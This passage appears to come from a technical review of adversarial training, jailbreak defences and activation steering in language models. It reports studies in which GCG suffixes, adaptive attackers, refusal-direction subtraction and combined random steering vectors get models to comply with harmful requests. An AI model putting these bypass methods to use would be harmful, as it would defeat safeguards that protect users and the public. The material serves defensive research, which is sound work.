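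Training against normal steps wouldn't reduce accuracy in the two-dimensional example, because the weight it can remove, the one on y, is useless. But real classifiers sometimes need a feature that varies little, like the beak in Haldar and colleagues' example, and training against every normal step can reduce accuracy by removing it.

### Choosing the layer to perturb

Altinisik and colleagues credit robustness to the off-manifold examples that Yi and colleagues regard as harmful to accuracy. Their work tries to explain why adversarial training affects different kinds of model so differently. An earlier version, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), cites a typical image result in which adversarial training raised robustness by about 40 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by 8 per cent.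 In a comparable result for text classifiers such as BERT, robustness rose by 10 per cent and accuracy by 1 per cent.

They measured the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each layer with the two-nearest-neighbour estimator and divided it by the number of coordinates in that layer. A low ratio means natural inputs use little of the available space. They also generated adversarial examples and measured how much of each one's activation fell outside the main directions of variation in natural activations, to estimate how far the example was off the manifold.

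The ratio fell from the early layers to the late ones in the study's two encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa, which turn a whole text into a representation for tasks such as classification. It rose in image models and in decoders (LLaMA-2, Vicuna and Mistral), which write text one token at a time. With few exceptions, adversarial examples were further off the manifold at layers where the ratio was low. This makes sense because a low ratio leaves more directions that lead off the manifold. Schulte and Rügamer's objection to such estimates applies to these ratios too.

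Standard adversarial training perturbs the input or the first layer. In image models the first layer has a low ratio, so the training examples lie mostly off the manifold, and the model becomes more robust but less accurate. In encoders the first layer has a high ratio, so the examples stay closer to the manifold. Accuracy stays the same or improves, and robustness improves only a little. These results are the paper's evidence for linking off-manifold examples to robustness and on-manifold examples to generalisation, and they agree with what Stutz and colleagues found for image classifiers.

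Altinisik and colleagues derived a training method called SMAAT from this. It finds the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension and searches for the worst perturbation there instead of at the model's input. In the encoders, this was always the last layer. They trained only the final classifier, on perturbed versions of its input vector, and froze the rest of the model.

The two-dimensional example shows how this can work. Suppose the last layer's activation is (1, 0) and a linear classifier has weights (1, 50). The score is 1, but a worst-case step of length 0.03 lowers it by 0.03 × √(1² + 50²), or about 1.5. Training against such steps penalizes large weights. The weight of 50 doesn't help classify natural data, so it shrinks, and once it reaches zero the same attacker can lower the score by only 0.03. SMAAT gets this effect without estimating the manifold, and uses the manifold's dimension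 only to choose a layer.

Altinisik and colleagues trained three encoders as safety filters to recognise harmful prompts, then attacked them with GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens that defeats a safeguard when appended to a prompt. The table, from the earlier version, gives the percentage of attacked harmful prompts that each filter still recognised. AdvBench is a list of harmful requests, and HH-RLHF is a larger collection of human judgements about helpful and harmful replies. FreeLB++ is adversarial training at the first layer.

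| Filter and dataset | Standard training | FreeLB++ | SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AdvBench | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| RoBERTa, AdvBench | 0 | 0 | 99.2 |
| DistilBERT, AdvBench | 0 | 0 | 97.5 |
| BERT, HH-RLHF | 26.4 | 48.5 | 51.6 |
| RoBERTa, HH-RLHF | 0.3 | 34.0 | 96.8 |
| DistilBERT, HH-RLHF | 6.5 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

Accuracy without an attack stayed within half a percentage point of standard training. The unattacked filters were nearly perfect on AdvBench, so the task seems easy and the results there are less decisive than they look. On HH-RLHF, SMAAT was far better than first-layer training only for RoBERTa. For the other two filters it was ahead by 3 and 5 points, and about half or more of the attacked prompts got through. These results also cover only one kind of attack, which adds an odd-looking string to a prompt. A fluent rewording could produce an activation much closer to natural ones,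 and there is no particular reason to expect training against off-manifold steps to protect against that.

To test the link with dimension more directly, Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT on restaurant and business reviews with the perturbation at eight different depths. Robustness to word substitutions rose steadily with depth, while clean accuracy barely changed. That result alone could reflect depth rather than dimension, since later layers are closer to the output. In their conference slides, they report the same relation between dimension and robustness for LLaMA-2 and for VGG, an image classifier. Dimension rises with depth in those kinds of model, so depth alone can't explain the relation.

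The earlier version also compares SMAAT with TMD, a manifold-constrained defence that projects last-layer activations back onto an estimate of the manifold before BERT classifies them. On the three datasets, BERT's average accuracy under three word-substitution attacks was between 35 and 58 per cent with TMD and between 67 and 76 per cent with SMAAT. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that errors in TMD's estimate of the manifold account for the gap. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because TMD corrects activations at run time while SMAAT retrains the classifier. It does show that keeping activations near an estimated manifold can protect less than training the classifier to handle activations that leave it.

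SMAAT has less to offer for chat models, which are decoders. In the earlier version's measurements, the decoder layer with the lowest dimension was always the first, so using SMAAT on these models amounts to standard adversarial training. The saving in computing time is also unclear, because the published abstract reports a cut of 25 to 33 per cent, whereas the earlier version reports that the method needs only 25 to 33 per cent of the time.

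### Matching a disguised request to a plain one

Tangent propagation works with infinitely small steps, and this is a weakness even on the manifold. Take an image of a white line one pixel wide. When the line moves two pixels to the right, the new image has no white pixel in common with the old one, and no step along the original tangent direction leads to it. Ghosh and Thiery therefore recommend consistency training, in which a developer makes a realistic change to an input and penalises any difference in the output. They also prove how the two methods are related. Let S be a change of size ε that begins in the direction v. Then, as ε shrinks to zero,

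‖f(S(x)) − f(x)‖² / ε² → ‖J(x)v‖²

The right-hand side is the tangent penalty. Consistency training is therefore tangent propagation with finite steps instead of infinitesimal ones, so it can follow the manifold where it curves.

Activation consistency training applies this idea to jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, extended it to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The training data are pairs of prompts: a plain harmful request, and a disguised version that gets the original model to comply. The penalty is the squared distance between the activations that the two prompts produce, summed over every layer and over the last few tokens that both prompts share:

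penalty = sum of ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h₀ comes from a frozen copy of the original model. The shared tokens are usually about six markers that close the user's message and open the model's reply. If the penalty reaches zero, the model starts its reply to the disguised request from the same internal state as for the plain request, which it already refuses. A second penalty keeps the activations on harmless prompts unchanged.

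The relation to tangent propagation is only an analogy, because a disguise replaces the whole prompt and can't be shrunk to zero. But this difference gives the method an advantage against an attacker with text access. The prompts before and after the disguise are both real, so both activations belong to the reachable set. The training therefore covers movements that a prompt can cause, whether along the manifold or off it, and doesn't need an estimate of the manifold.

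Shah and colleagues compared it with output consistency training, which uses the same pairs but trains the model to reproduce the reply it gave to the plain prompt. They tested both against an adaptive attacker, a second language model trained separately against each defended model. They also tested defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model processes for a user. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which at least one of 40 jailbreak attempts succeeded, and the percentage of injection tasks for which at least one of 8 attempts succeeded.

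| Model | Jailbreak: no defence | Jailbreak: activations | Jailbreak: outputs | Injection: no defence | Injection: activations | Injection: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 37 | 57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0 | 30 | 96 | 59 | 94 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 14 | 36 | 100 | 63 | 81 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 0 | 15 | 91 | 50 | 42–43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 33 | 57 | 100 | 96–100 | 98–100 |

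(Two of the paper's own tables disagree where the entry is a range.)

These results are strong for jailbreaks, since adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. They are much weaker for injection. Against a fixed set of injections, the defended Qwen3-8B failed 0.7 per cent of the time, but an adaptive attacker succeeded on 59 per cent of tasks in the same benchmark. One likely reason is that the penalty covers only the last few tokens before the reply, so the model can still draw on the injected text in the prompt as it writes. Once the reply has started, a refusal may be easier to maintain than a long, correct answer to the user's task.

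The two defences reduced the model's usefulness by different amounts. Jailbreak training on activations lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3 to 8 percentage points, while training on outputs lowered them by about 0.4 to 2.4. Some of the extra robustness from training on activations may come from this larger drop. Shah and colleagues also didn't test attackers who can use the model's gradients, and they say these attackers may get past the defence.

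An attacker with access to activations seems able to bypass the defence easily. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the defended and original models' activations at the shared tokens to get one direction per layer. In Qwen3-8B, adding these directions to the original model made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting them from the defended model made it comply with most of them. The effect was partial in three of the other four models. Adding the directions at moderate strength caused almost no refusals of harmless prompts, but at the highest strength the refusal rate rose to about 21 per cent.

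### Training without the refusal direction

Refusal-feature adversarial training prepares a model for the loss of one such direction. Its designers found that different jailbreaks tend to work in the same way, by weakening the part of the activation that lies along the refusal direction. During training, they remove that part themselves:

h′ = h − (h · r)r

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The model then learns to refuse harmful prompts from the altered activation h′. This replaces the costly search for a worst-case perturbation with a single subtraction, which they argue is a good approximation to it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a broader alternative, latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's hidden layers to guard against failures that nobody has foreseen.

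The subtraction doesn't depend on the manifold, so it can move an activation off the manifold or along it. Suppose a natural activation is (1, 0), on the horizontal axis, and r is (0.6, 0.8). Then h · r is 0.6 and h′ is (0.64, −0.48), well off the axis. A model with the slope of 50 in the vertical direction would get this example badly wrong, so training would reduce the slope. If r were (1, 0) instead, h′ would be (0, 0), still on the axis, and the slope would stay at 50. So whether the method makes a model stable across the manifold depends on where the refusal direction points.

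In a layer with thousands of coordinates, the refusal direction r presumably has components both along the manifold and across it. If an attacker finds another direction that suppresses refusal, the model will not have been trained directly against it, although the training may carry over. A constrained version would be easy to build by projecting r onto the estimated tangent directions before subtracting it, and a fair comparison of the two versions would show how the constraint affects robustness.

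## Which internal states a text prompt can produce

Someone with access to a model's activations can subtract the refusal direction from them. A text prompt can produce the resulting internal state only if that state is in the reachable set, which contains every state that some prompt produces. This set includes much more than the activations of natural text.

An ordinary question about gardening produces an activation near the activation manifold. Adding a string of random tokens to the question probably moves the activation some way off the manifold, but it is still in the reachable set because somebody can type that string. If an engineer then adds a large steering vector, the resulting activation may be outside both the manifold and the reachable set. In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (2025), activations under optimised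 suffixes resembled those under random suffixes and stayed closer to normal processing than steered activations did.

### Steering as a question of surjectivity

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that for any given steered activation, almost surely no prompt would produce it without steering. A function is surjective if every point in its target space is the output for some input, so the function from prompts to activations is almost surely not surjective.

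They build on a proof by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the model's random initial weights, and gradient descent preserves the property. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues also compared 100,000 real prompts with one another, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same activation.

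Mishra and colleagues extend this in three theorems. The first shows that if the weights and the steering vector are both random, the probability that a steered activation equals the natural activation of any prompt is zero. In practice, engineers compute steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the second theorem covers vectors that are the difference between two averages of activations. It requires at least two prompts in each average, because with one prompt in each, the vector would be the exact difference between two activations, and adding it to one would give the other. The third theorem shows that if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, steering with the same vector almost surely fails to match at the next token.

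The proofs treat the distance between a steered and a natural activation as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, which means it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one set of weights by hand for which the distance is not zero.

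A model with a single weight w shows why the exceptions are so rare. Suppose prompts A, B and C produce the activations w, w² and w³, and someone steers A by adding the average of B's and C's activations minus A's own activation. The steered activation is (w² + w³)/2, which equals one of the three natural activations only if w is 0, 1 or −2. A randomly chosen w has probability zero of being one of these values.

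### Two searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three chat models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer. They steered the models away from refusal on ten harmful prompts and towards an "evil" persona on ten others.

The first search went token by token. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so the search could try every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keep the one whose activation matched, and move on to the second. With natural activations, the distance to the best token was about zero, and the search recovered the whole prompt. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because even the nearest token's activation was far away. Continuing with the nearest token anyway usually recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it had without steering.

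This search assumes that the matching prompt lines up with the original prompt, position by position. The first position has only as many candidates as the vocabulary has tokens, so the failure is little evidence about prompts that put a long passage before the request.

The second search allowed such passages. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request, then compared activations at the positions the two versions shared. In the Llama model, adding more examples moved the activations further from the steered ones, even though the model refused less often with 32 or 64 examples. In the other models, the distance grew only slightly. The examples seem to have changed the model's behaviour through a different internal mechanism from steering.

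A smaller experiment gives even clearer evidence that the same output can come from different internal states. The Llama model was asked to copy out a steered response and did so word for word, but its activations at those words still didn't match the steered ones.

### Why an exact match may not matter

The theorems are less informative about attacks than they seem. Prompts are countable and activation space is continuous, so it is no surprise that a steered activation exactly matches none of the activations prompts produce. That does not rule out a prompt whose activation is very close. Similarly, a dart thrown at a sheet of paper has zero probability of hitting a point whose coordinates are both fractions, yet there are such points as close as you like to wherever it lands.

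By the same standard, two paraphrases of a question never produce the same activation, though the model may answer both the same way. The counting argument applies equally to steering with and without a manifold constraint. An edit that lands halfway between two natural activations might lie on the manifold and still match no prompt. We therefore can't use non-surjectivity to judge whether a constraint makes steering safer.

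The main question is how close a prompt can come to a given internal state, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. Counting prompts doesn't settle it, but the count is large enough that a near match may be possible. Dividing each of 4,096 coordinates in half gives about 10¹²³³ cells, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are already more prompts than that at a length of 242 tokens, though they are surely not spread evenly over the cells. Different prompts also don't have to produce activations that are far apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nikolaou and colleagues found two prompts whose middle-layer activations were only 0.129 apart, still well above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

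Conversely, edits to activations can reproduce a prompt's effect. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out that we can always write a prompt's effect on later tokens as a change to their activations. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token can affect an attention head's output exactly as adding a prompt token would. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far. Suppose the existing token has weight 2 and value 1, and the added token would have weight 1 and value 4. Together they contribute 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6 with a total weight of 3. Giving the existing token weight 3 and value 2 contributes exactly the same.

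The weights depend on which later token uses the information, so the match holds only for some later activations. For other activations, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from that set. The proof covers one layer with everything else fixed, and Zhu and Zhu don't claim that the whole model behaves identically. The proof also shows that an edit can imitate a prompt, but an attacker limited to text needs the reverse.

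*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether text can reproduce a steering vector's effect. Optimised text reproduced the effect of a vector for answering in German almost perfectly, but that of an anti-refusal vector only partly when a stricter judge scored the answers. So the lack of an exact match between prompted and steered states offers no general protection, though some gap remains for refusal.

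A further test by Mishra and colleagues suggests that the gap between text attacks and steering can be large in a hardened model. In six ordinary chat models, a simple text attack avoided refusal on 77 to 99.7 per cent of harmful requests, and steering did so on 98 to 100 per cent. In a Llama model with latent adversarial training, the text attack never worked, while steering worked 91 per cent of the time. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, a lenient standard for both attacks. They also tried only one fixed text attack on the hardened model, and an adaptive one might have sometimes succeeded.

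### Basins that absorb small changes

A near match is good enough for an attacker if later layers shrink the remaining error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by rotating an early activation a through an angle α, without changing its length:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d

Here d is a unit vector perpendicular to a. In six models, rotations had little effect on the activation near the end of the network until they reached a breaking angle.

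The breaking angle was slightly smaller for directions representing concepts such as gender and wealth than for mixtures of two of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the difference with an exponent p, which would be 2 if mixtures were no different and was about 2.3 for concept directions. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture therefore has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/2.3), or about 1.05, times as far to break out. Individual directions differ much more. By one measure, the most responsive direction had about 70 times the effect of the least responsive. Resistance to random noise is therefore weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who can search for a sensitive direction.

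*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the next few layers stretched or compressed each part of circles drawn through natural activations. The layers compressed the region around each natural activation and stretched the space between these regions, so natural activations sit in separate basins. Artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as natural ones mostly shared a single basin.

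The artificial activations also seemed to drift back towards natural regions in later layers, though the evidence for this is indirect. Natural activations get longer from layer to layer. Artificial ones often shrink at first, then after several layers start growing at a similar rate.

On this account, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. Finlayson and colleagues found a basin for refusal and one for compliance in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Pushing a single token into the refusal basin at the start of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" made the model refuse, and the tokens after it mostly stayed there. They call the work largely exploratory, and their refusal maps show only three replies. They had more data on languages, where an English text continued in Chinese 78 per cent of the time when they chose the steering strength separately for each activation, so that the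 activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. The best fixed strength achieved 75 per cent.

A one-dimensional model shows how basins affect small and large changes. Let each layer replace x with 1.5x − 0.5x³, and let natural activations sit at −1 for refusal and 1 for compliance. If an attacker pushes a refusing activation up by 0.6, to −0.4, the next four layers take it to −0.57, −0.76, −0.92 and −0.99, and the model still refuses. A push of 1.2 moves the activation to 0.2, and the next six layers take it to 0.995, so the model complies.

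Both pushes move the activation away from the natural states. Later layers undo the small push, but they complete the large one because it carries the activation across the boundary at zero. Later layers help an attacker with text access in the same way. The attacker only needs a prompt that puts a harmful request anywhere in the compliance basin, and doesn't have to reproduce a steered activation.

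### Small changes that weaken refusal

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, study the small changes that do get through. A refusal-escape direction is a direction in which a slight change to the input vectors moves the model from refusing towards answering, without changing how harmful it takes the request to be. Let Y be the direction in the last layer that separates answering from refusing, and J the Jacobian from input to last layer. The input change that favours answering most is then JᵀY. Chen and colleagues remove from it the part that would alter the harmful meaning:

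R = JᵀY − (the part of JᵀY along meaning-changing directions)

Suppose the input has two coordinates, only the horizontal one affects the perceived harm, and JᵀY is (3, 4). Then R is (0, 4), and a vertical step of 0.1 raises the answering signal by 0.4 without changing the perceived harm. If refusal depended only on perceived harm, R would be zero. A fluent rewording that keeps the harmful meaning can follow R along the manifold, and a nonsense suffix can follow it off the manifold, so separating out R is different from separating tangent and normal directions.

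Chen and colleagues prove that R is an exact sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Some arise inside the network, where attention, the feed-forward layers, normalisation (which rescales activations) or the residual connections (which add each block's input to its output) let other features of the input affect how perceived harm leads to refusal. Another, which they call the terminal source, arises at the end of the network because part of the answer-or-refuse direction is unrelated to perceived harm.

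The contributions from normalisation, the residual connections and the terminal source each vanish only under an exact condition on the surrounding network, so training can't simply switch them off. The attention and feed-forward layers therefore have to cancel them while also producing good answers to harmless requests.

This leads to a trade-off between safety and usefulness. If a real-analytic function equals 2x between 0 and 1, it equals 2x everywhere, so it can't also equal x² between 5 and 6. Similarly, exact cancellation around harmful inputs fixes what these layers do around harmless ones. If good answers require different behavior there, no setting of the weights can produce both exact cancellation and good answers.

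But the trade-off, like non-surjectivity, depends on requiring an exact match. A polynomial can come as close as you like to 2x on the first interval and x² on the second, although a closer fit may need more terms. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that partial suppression may be enough in practice, and they don't prove that the two requirements conflict in every model.

Chen and colleagues tested five models and five existing attacks, with 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination. They followed a straight line from the input vectors of each refused prompt to those of its jailbreak version. Many points in the first 5 per cent of the line already produced harmful answers, but these points generally match no text, so an attacker who writes prompts has to skip them. Refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the shift towards answering, and the terminal source contributed most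 consistently. The result for refusal-escape directions is weaker than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues represented the harmful meaning by a single direction in a very large space, and removing one direction usually leaves most of a change intact.

### Which constraint matters for which attacker

An attacker who can only write prompts can't exploit directions along which no prompt moves the activations. But a manifold estimated from natural text also leaves out states that this attacker can reach with nonsense suffixes. Defences that detect or repair unnatural activations could help against these suffixes. They are much less useful against a fluent jailbreak that passes through ordinary-looking states to reach the region of activation space where the model complies.

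Restricting a probe or a steering method to the manifold could matter most against an attacker who can edit activations, but it doesn't stop them from changing the model's behaviour. Later layers may absorb a small edit, but a larger one can move a harmful request's activation into the compliance basin, where it may look natural to any check in a later layer.

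## Steering a language model with and without keeping to its natural activations

Developers can steer a model too, usually for reasons unrelated to security, such as stopping it from refusing harmless questions. The steering applies to everyone's prompts, including an attacker's. An attacker limited to text can't change the steering vector but may still benefit from it, because it creates activations that no prompt could produce alone.

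### Random vectors and harmless concepts

Adding a random vector is the simplest test of the side effects of unconstrained steering, since the vector represents nothing in particular. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added random vectors to the activations at one layer of several chat models. They used 100 harmful requests, all of which the models refused without steering. Another language model judged the replies and counted incoherent ones as safe.

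Random steering raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0 per cent to between 1 and 13 per cent, depending on the model and the request. At strengths that left general ability almost intact, 1,000 random vectors produced harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's rate was highest for requests about fraud and deception, at 13 per cent, and it gave almost no harmful answers about sexual content.

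For Llama, the vector was three-quarters as long as an average activation. A random vector is almost perpendicular to the activation it is added to, so one of this length turns the activation by about 37 degrees and makes it about a quarter longer. Because the direction is random, nearly all of this movement is off the manifold. The result supports the idea that unconstrained steering can do damage in directions that nobody has checked.

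However, vectors that did represent something were about as harmful. Korznikov and colleagues took 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts. Steering Llama with them produced harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time, and 817 of them produced a harmful answer to at least one request. The most effective directions represented seemingly innocent concepts, such as "brand identity". No direction worked on more than 35 of the 100 requests, so a developer can't screen directions by testing a few prompts.

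These directions come from natural activations, but steering can make a concept far stronger than any text would, so steering along them may also push activations off the manifold. A better control would be random vectors of the same length, restricted to estimated tangent directions. If those caused fewer harmful answers, the reduction would be due to the manifold constraint.

An attacker who can steer the model doesn't have to rely on finding a lucky random vector. Korznikov and colleagues combined several random vectors into one that raised compliance with requests they hadn't used to build it. The rate rose about fourfold on average, and from 5.7 to 63.4 per cent in Falcon3-7B, although it fell in one Qwen model. Some companies let customers steer models through a public interface, so steering doesn't always require access to the weights.

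### When the developer steers and the user attacks

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* reports experiments on over-refusal, where a model rejects harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The researchers steered four chat models to reduce it, using five methods. They then tested harmful requests, both alone and with 25 published jailbreak texts in front.

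The table gives safety scores out of 100 for two of the methods, where higher is safer. The first method adds a difference between mean activations, computed from examples that include refusals of harmful requests. The second, partial orthogonalisation, finds the direction associated with false refusals, subtracts any part that lies along the direction for justified refusals, and removes the remaining direction from the model's activations.

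| Model | Plain: unsteered | Plain: mean difference | Plain: orthogonalised | Jailbreak: unsteered | Jailbreak: mean difference | Jailbreak: orthogonalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 93 | 94 | 55 | 27 | 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88 | 86 | 93 | 60 | 44 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 87 | 96 | 92 | 77 | 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92 | 96 | 96 | 60 | 44 | 50 |

Steering reduced over-refusal. For example, steering with the mean difference raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmless but dangerous-sounding requests from 84 to 92 per cent. The models mostly kept their general knowledge, arithmetic and fluency, and mostly still refused harmful requests made without a jailbreak. But safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 points for every method in every model. The jailbreaks came from a fixed list, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often.

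In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used adaptive attackers that could only send prompts and read replies. They tested three older chat models with two kinds of steering vector built from harmless data. One kind made the models more compliant, and the other made them answer in JSON, a structured data format.

Even without a jailbreak, compliance steering raised the success rate of harmful requests in Llama-3-8B from 2 to 38.5 per cent. The benefit was that refusals of harmless requests fell from 2 per cent to zero. JSON steering, which has no obvious connection with safety, raised the success rate in Llama-2-7B from 0 to 11.5 per cent.

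An automated attack that rewrites each request in response to the model's replies succeeded 77 per cent of the time against unsteered Llama-2. Its success rate rose to 95 per cent with compliance steering and 89 per cent with JSON steering. Two other attacks, tested on only 50 requests, succeeded on 2 to 7 more requests with steering than without it.

### How steering can leave plain refusals intact

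Xiong and colleagues suggest a simple explanation of how this happens. Suppose a language model refuses when a harmfulness score w · h is above zero, where h is the activation and w is a fixed list of weights. Adding αv to the activation changes the score by the same amount, α(w · v), for every prompt.

Suppose a plain harmful request scores 0.8, a jailbreak version of it scores 0.3, and steering lowers every score by 0.4. The model still refuses the plain request, which now scores 0.4, but complies with the jailbreak, which now scores −0.1. A developer who tests only plain requests would see no change in refusals.

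This can happen without the steered activation leaving the manifold. In a two-dimensional map of one late layer, Xiong and colleagues found that compliance steering moved about 61 per cent of harmful prompts to the harmless side, and JSON steering about 58 per cent. The mapping method distorts distances, so these percentages are only a rough guide. But if steering moves the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones, a manifold constraint won't prevent the damage and might even help steering cause it.

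A steered model's resistance to attack may depend more on which prompts the developer uses to build the steering vector than on whether steering keeps to the model's natural activations. In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues built the vector from both harmful and harmless prompts, and the steered model resisted attack better than it did under ordinary compliance steering.

Partial orthogonalisation also builds safety into the vector, but the table shows that its protection is limited. It leaves the activation's component along the justified-refusal direction unchanged, but jailbreaks still work more often. Refusal under attack must therefore also depend on other directions. Similarly, Korznikov and colleagues found that the harmful autoencoder directions they checked were almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. People who share steering vectors can also tamper with them. Making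 a tampered vector orthogonal to the refusal direction restores the activation's original component along that direction, but may not restore refusal.

### Validity decay

A manifold constraint may still preserve the quality of the output, even if it doesn't reliably prevent this damage. Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of quality under strong steering to what they call validity decay. They assume that every activation has a validity between 0 and 1, which measures how reliably the later layers can process it, and that validity falls with distance from the manifold. Steering strengthens the target behaviour but also lowers validity.

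Suppose, for illustration, that the effect of steering at strength m is m multiplied by a validity of 1/(1 + m²/4). Strengths of 1, 2 and 4 then give effects of 0.8, 1 and 0.8. Beyond a strength of 2, the effect falls because the loss of validity outweighs the added strength.

The random-vector experiments have a similar pattern. Harmful compliance in Falcon3-7B peaked at a steering strength of 0.75 and then fell, because the replies turned into nonsense. Validity decay is still an assumption, though. Xu and colleagues support it by fitting curves to output probabilities, but other explanations might produce curves of the same shape.

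If this is right, validity decay limits attackers as well as developers. An attacker who steers the model too hard gets gibberish, and a constraint that keeps activations valid would remove that limit.

### A limit on distance

The simplest constraint is to limit steering so that the activation stays within its natural range. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) collects activations from prompts on which the model already behaves as desired. It then steers each new activation as strongly as possible while keeping it within a set distance of that group.

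They measure the distance in units of natural variation, which makes it a Mahalanobis distance. When the coordinates vary independently, its formula is

distance² = (x₁/σ₁)² + (x₂/σ₂)² + …

where each x is the displacement from the group's mean along one coordinate and each σ is the group's standard deviation there. The limit is the distance within which 95 per cent of the group's own activations fall.

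Suppose a single coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and activations must stay within 2 standard deviations of the mean, so the permitted range is −4 to 4. If an activation starts at −10 and the steering vector has length 1, any strength from 6 to 14 brings it into range. The method uses 14, which moves the activation to 4, the far edge of the range.

If a second coordinate, which the vector doesn't affect, is four standard deviations from its mean, no strength can bring the activation within the natural range. The method therefore chooses the strength that gets closest, which is 10.

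The constraint is also looser than its name suggests. Vogels and colleagues first reduce the activations to their main directions of variation, keeping only 40 per cent of the variance. Steering can then move an activation arbitrarily far in the discarded directions without changing the measured distance. The discarded directions include most of those normal to the manifold, where unconstrained steering is supposed to be dangerous.

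The evaluation covered six chat models on seven short-answer tasks and three free-text tasks. The steering method with a distance limit gave the best overall control, but its text was somewhat less fluent than text from plain steering. A competing method without the limit sometimes produced repetitive nonsense.

One of the free-text tasks was to make models answer harmful requests. In-distribution steering overcame 63 to 99 per cent of refusals, compared with 73 to 98 per cent for plain steering at a fixed strength. It did better on the three larger models and slightly to moderately worse on the three smaller ones. Staying close to natural activations therefore didn't prevent steering from suppressing refusal, presumably because those activations include ones on which the model complies. Vogels and colleagues didn't test whether their method protects a model against jailbreaks, so its robustness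 to attack is unknown.

### A path through natural activations

A distance limit treats natural activations as a solid cloud, but they may form a hollow shape. If they are spread evenly around a circle, for example, their mean is at the centre, where the Mahalanobis distance is zero but there are no natural activations.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations over the questions with the same correct answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through them and steered the model by moving its activation along the curve.

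Ordinary steering moves the activation in a straight line instead. On a circle of radius 1 with seven evenly spaced days, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes about 0.22 from the centre. In the experiments, the model's answers along such lines jumped between days that aren't neighbours, while along the curve they passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order.

Wurgaft and colleagues found similar results for months, letters and ages. Near the middle of some straight paths, the model gave unrelated words a higher combined probability than any single item in the sequence. On average, steering along curved paths kept the output probabilities 2.8 times closer to those the model produces without steering than straight paths did. The method also worked on grids that the model had learned from its prompt, and on a small video model that predicts a car's movement.

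These experiments measured only control and naturalness, so robustness to attack is unknown here too. They also depended on knowing the order of the concepts in advance. Refusal has no such order, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave it to future work. If someone found a curve from refusal to compliance, it would pass only through natural activations, and people could steer the model along it in either direction.

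### Denoising a steered activation

Luo and colleagues don't need to know the shape of the manifold, because a diffusion model learns it from examples. In training, they take a natural activation z, mix it with random noise ε in the proportion (1 − t)z + tε, and train a network to predict ε − z from the mixture. The noise level t runs from 0, which is all activation, to 1, which is all noise. The correction after steering then has five steps:

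1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Standardise the result, by subtracting the natural mean of each coordinate and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Mix it half and half with random noise, which corresponds to t = 0.5.
4. Reduce t to zero over 20 noise levels. At each one, the network predicts ε − z, and the activation moves a short way in the opposite direction.
5. Undo the standardisation and pass the activation to the next layer.

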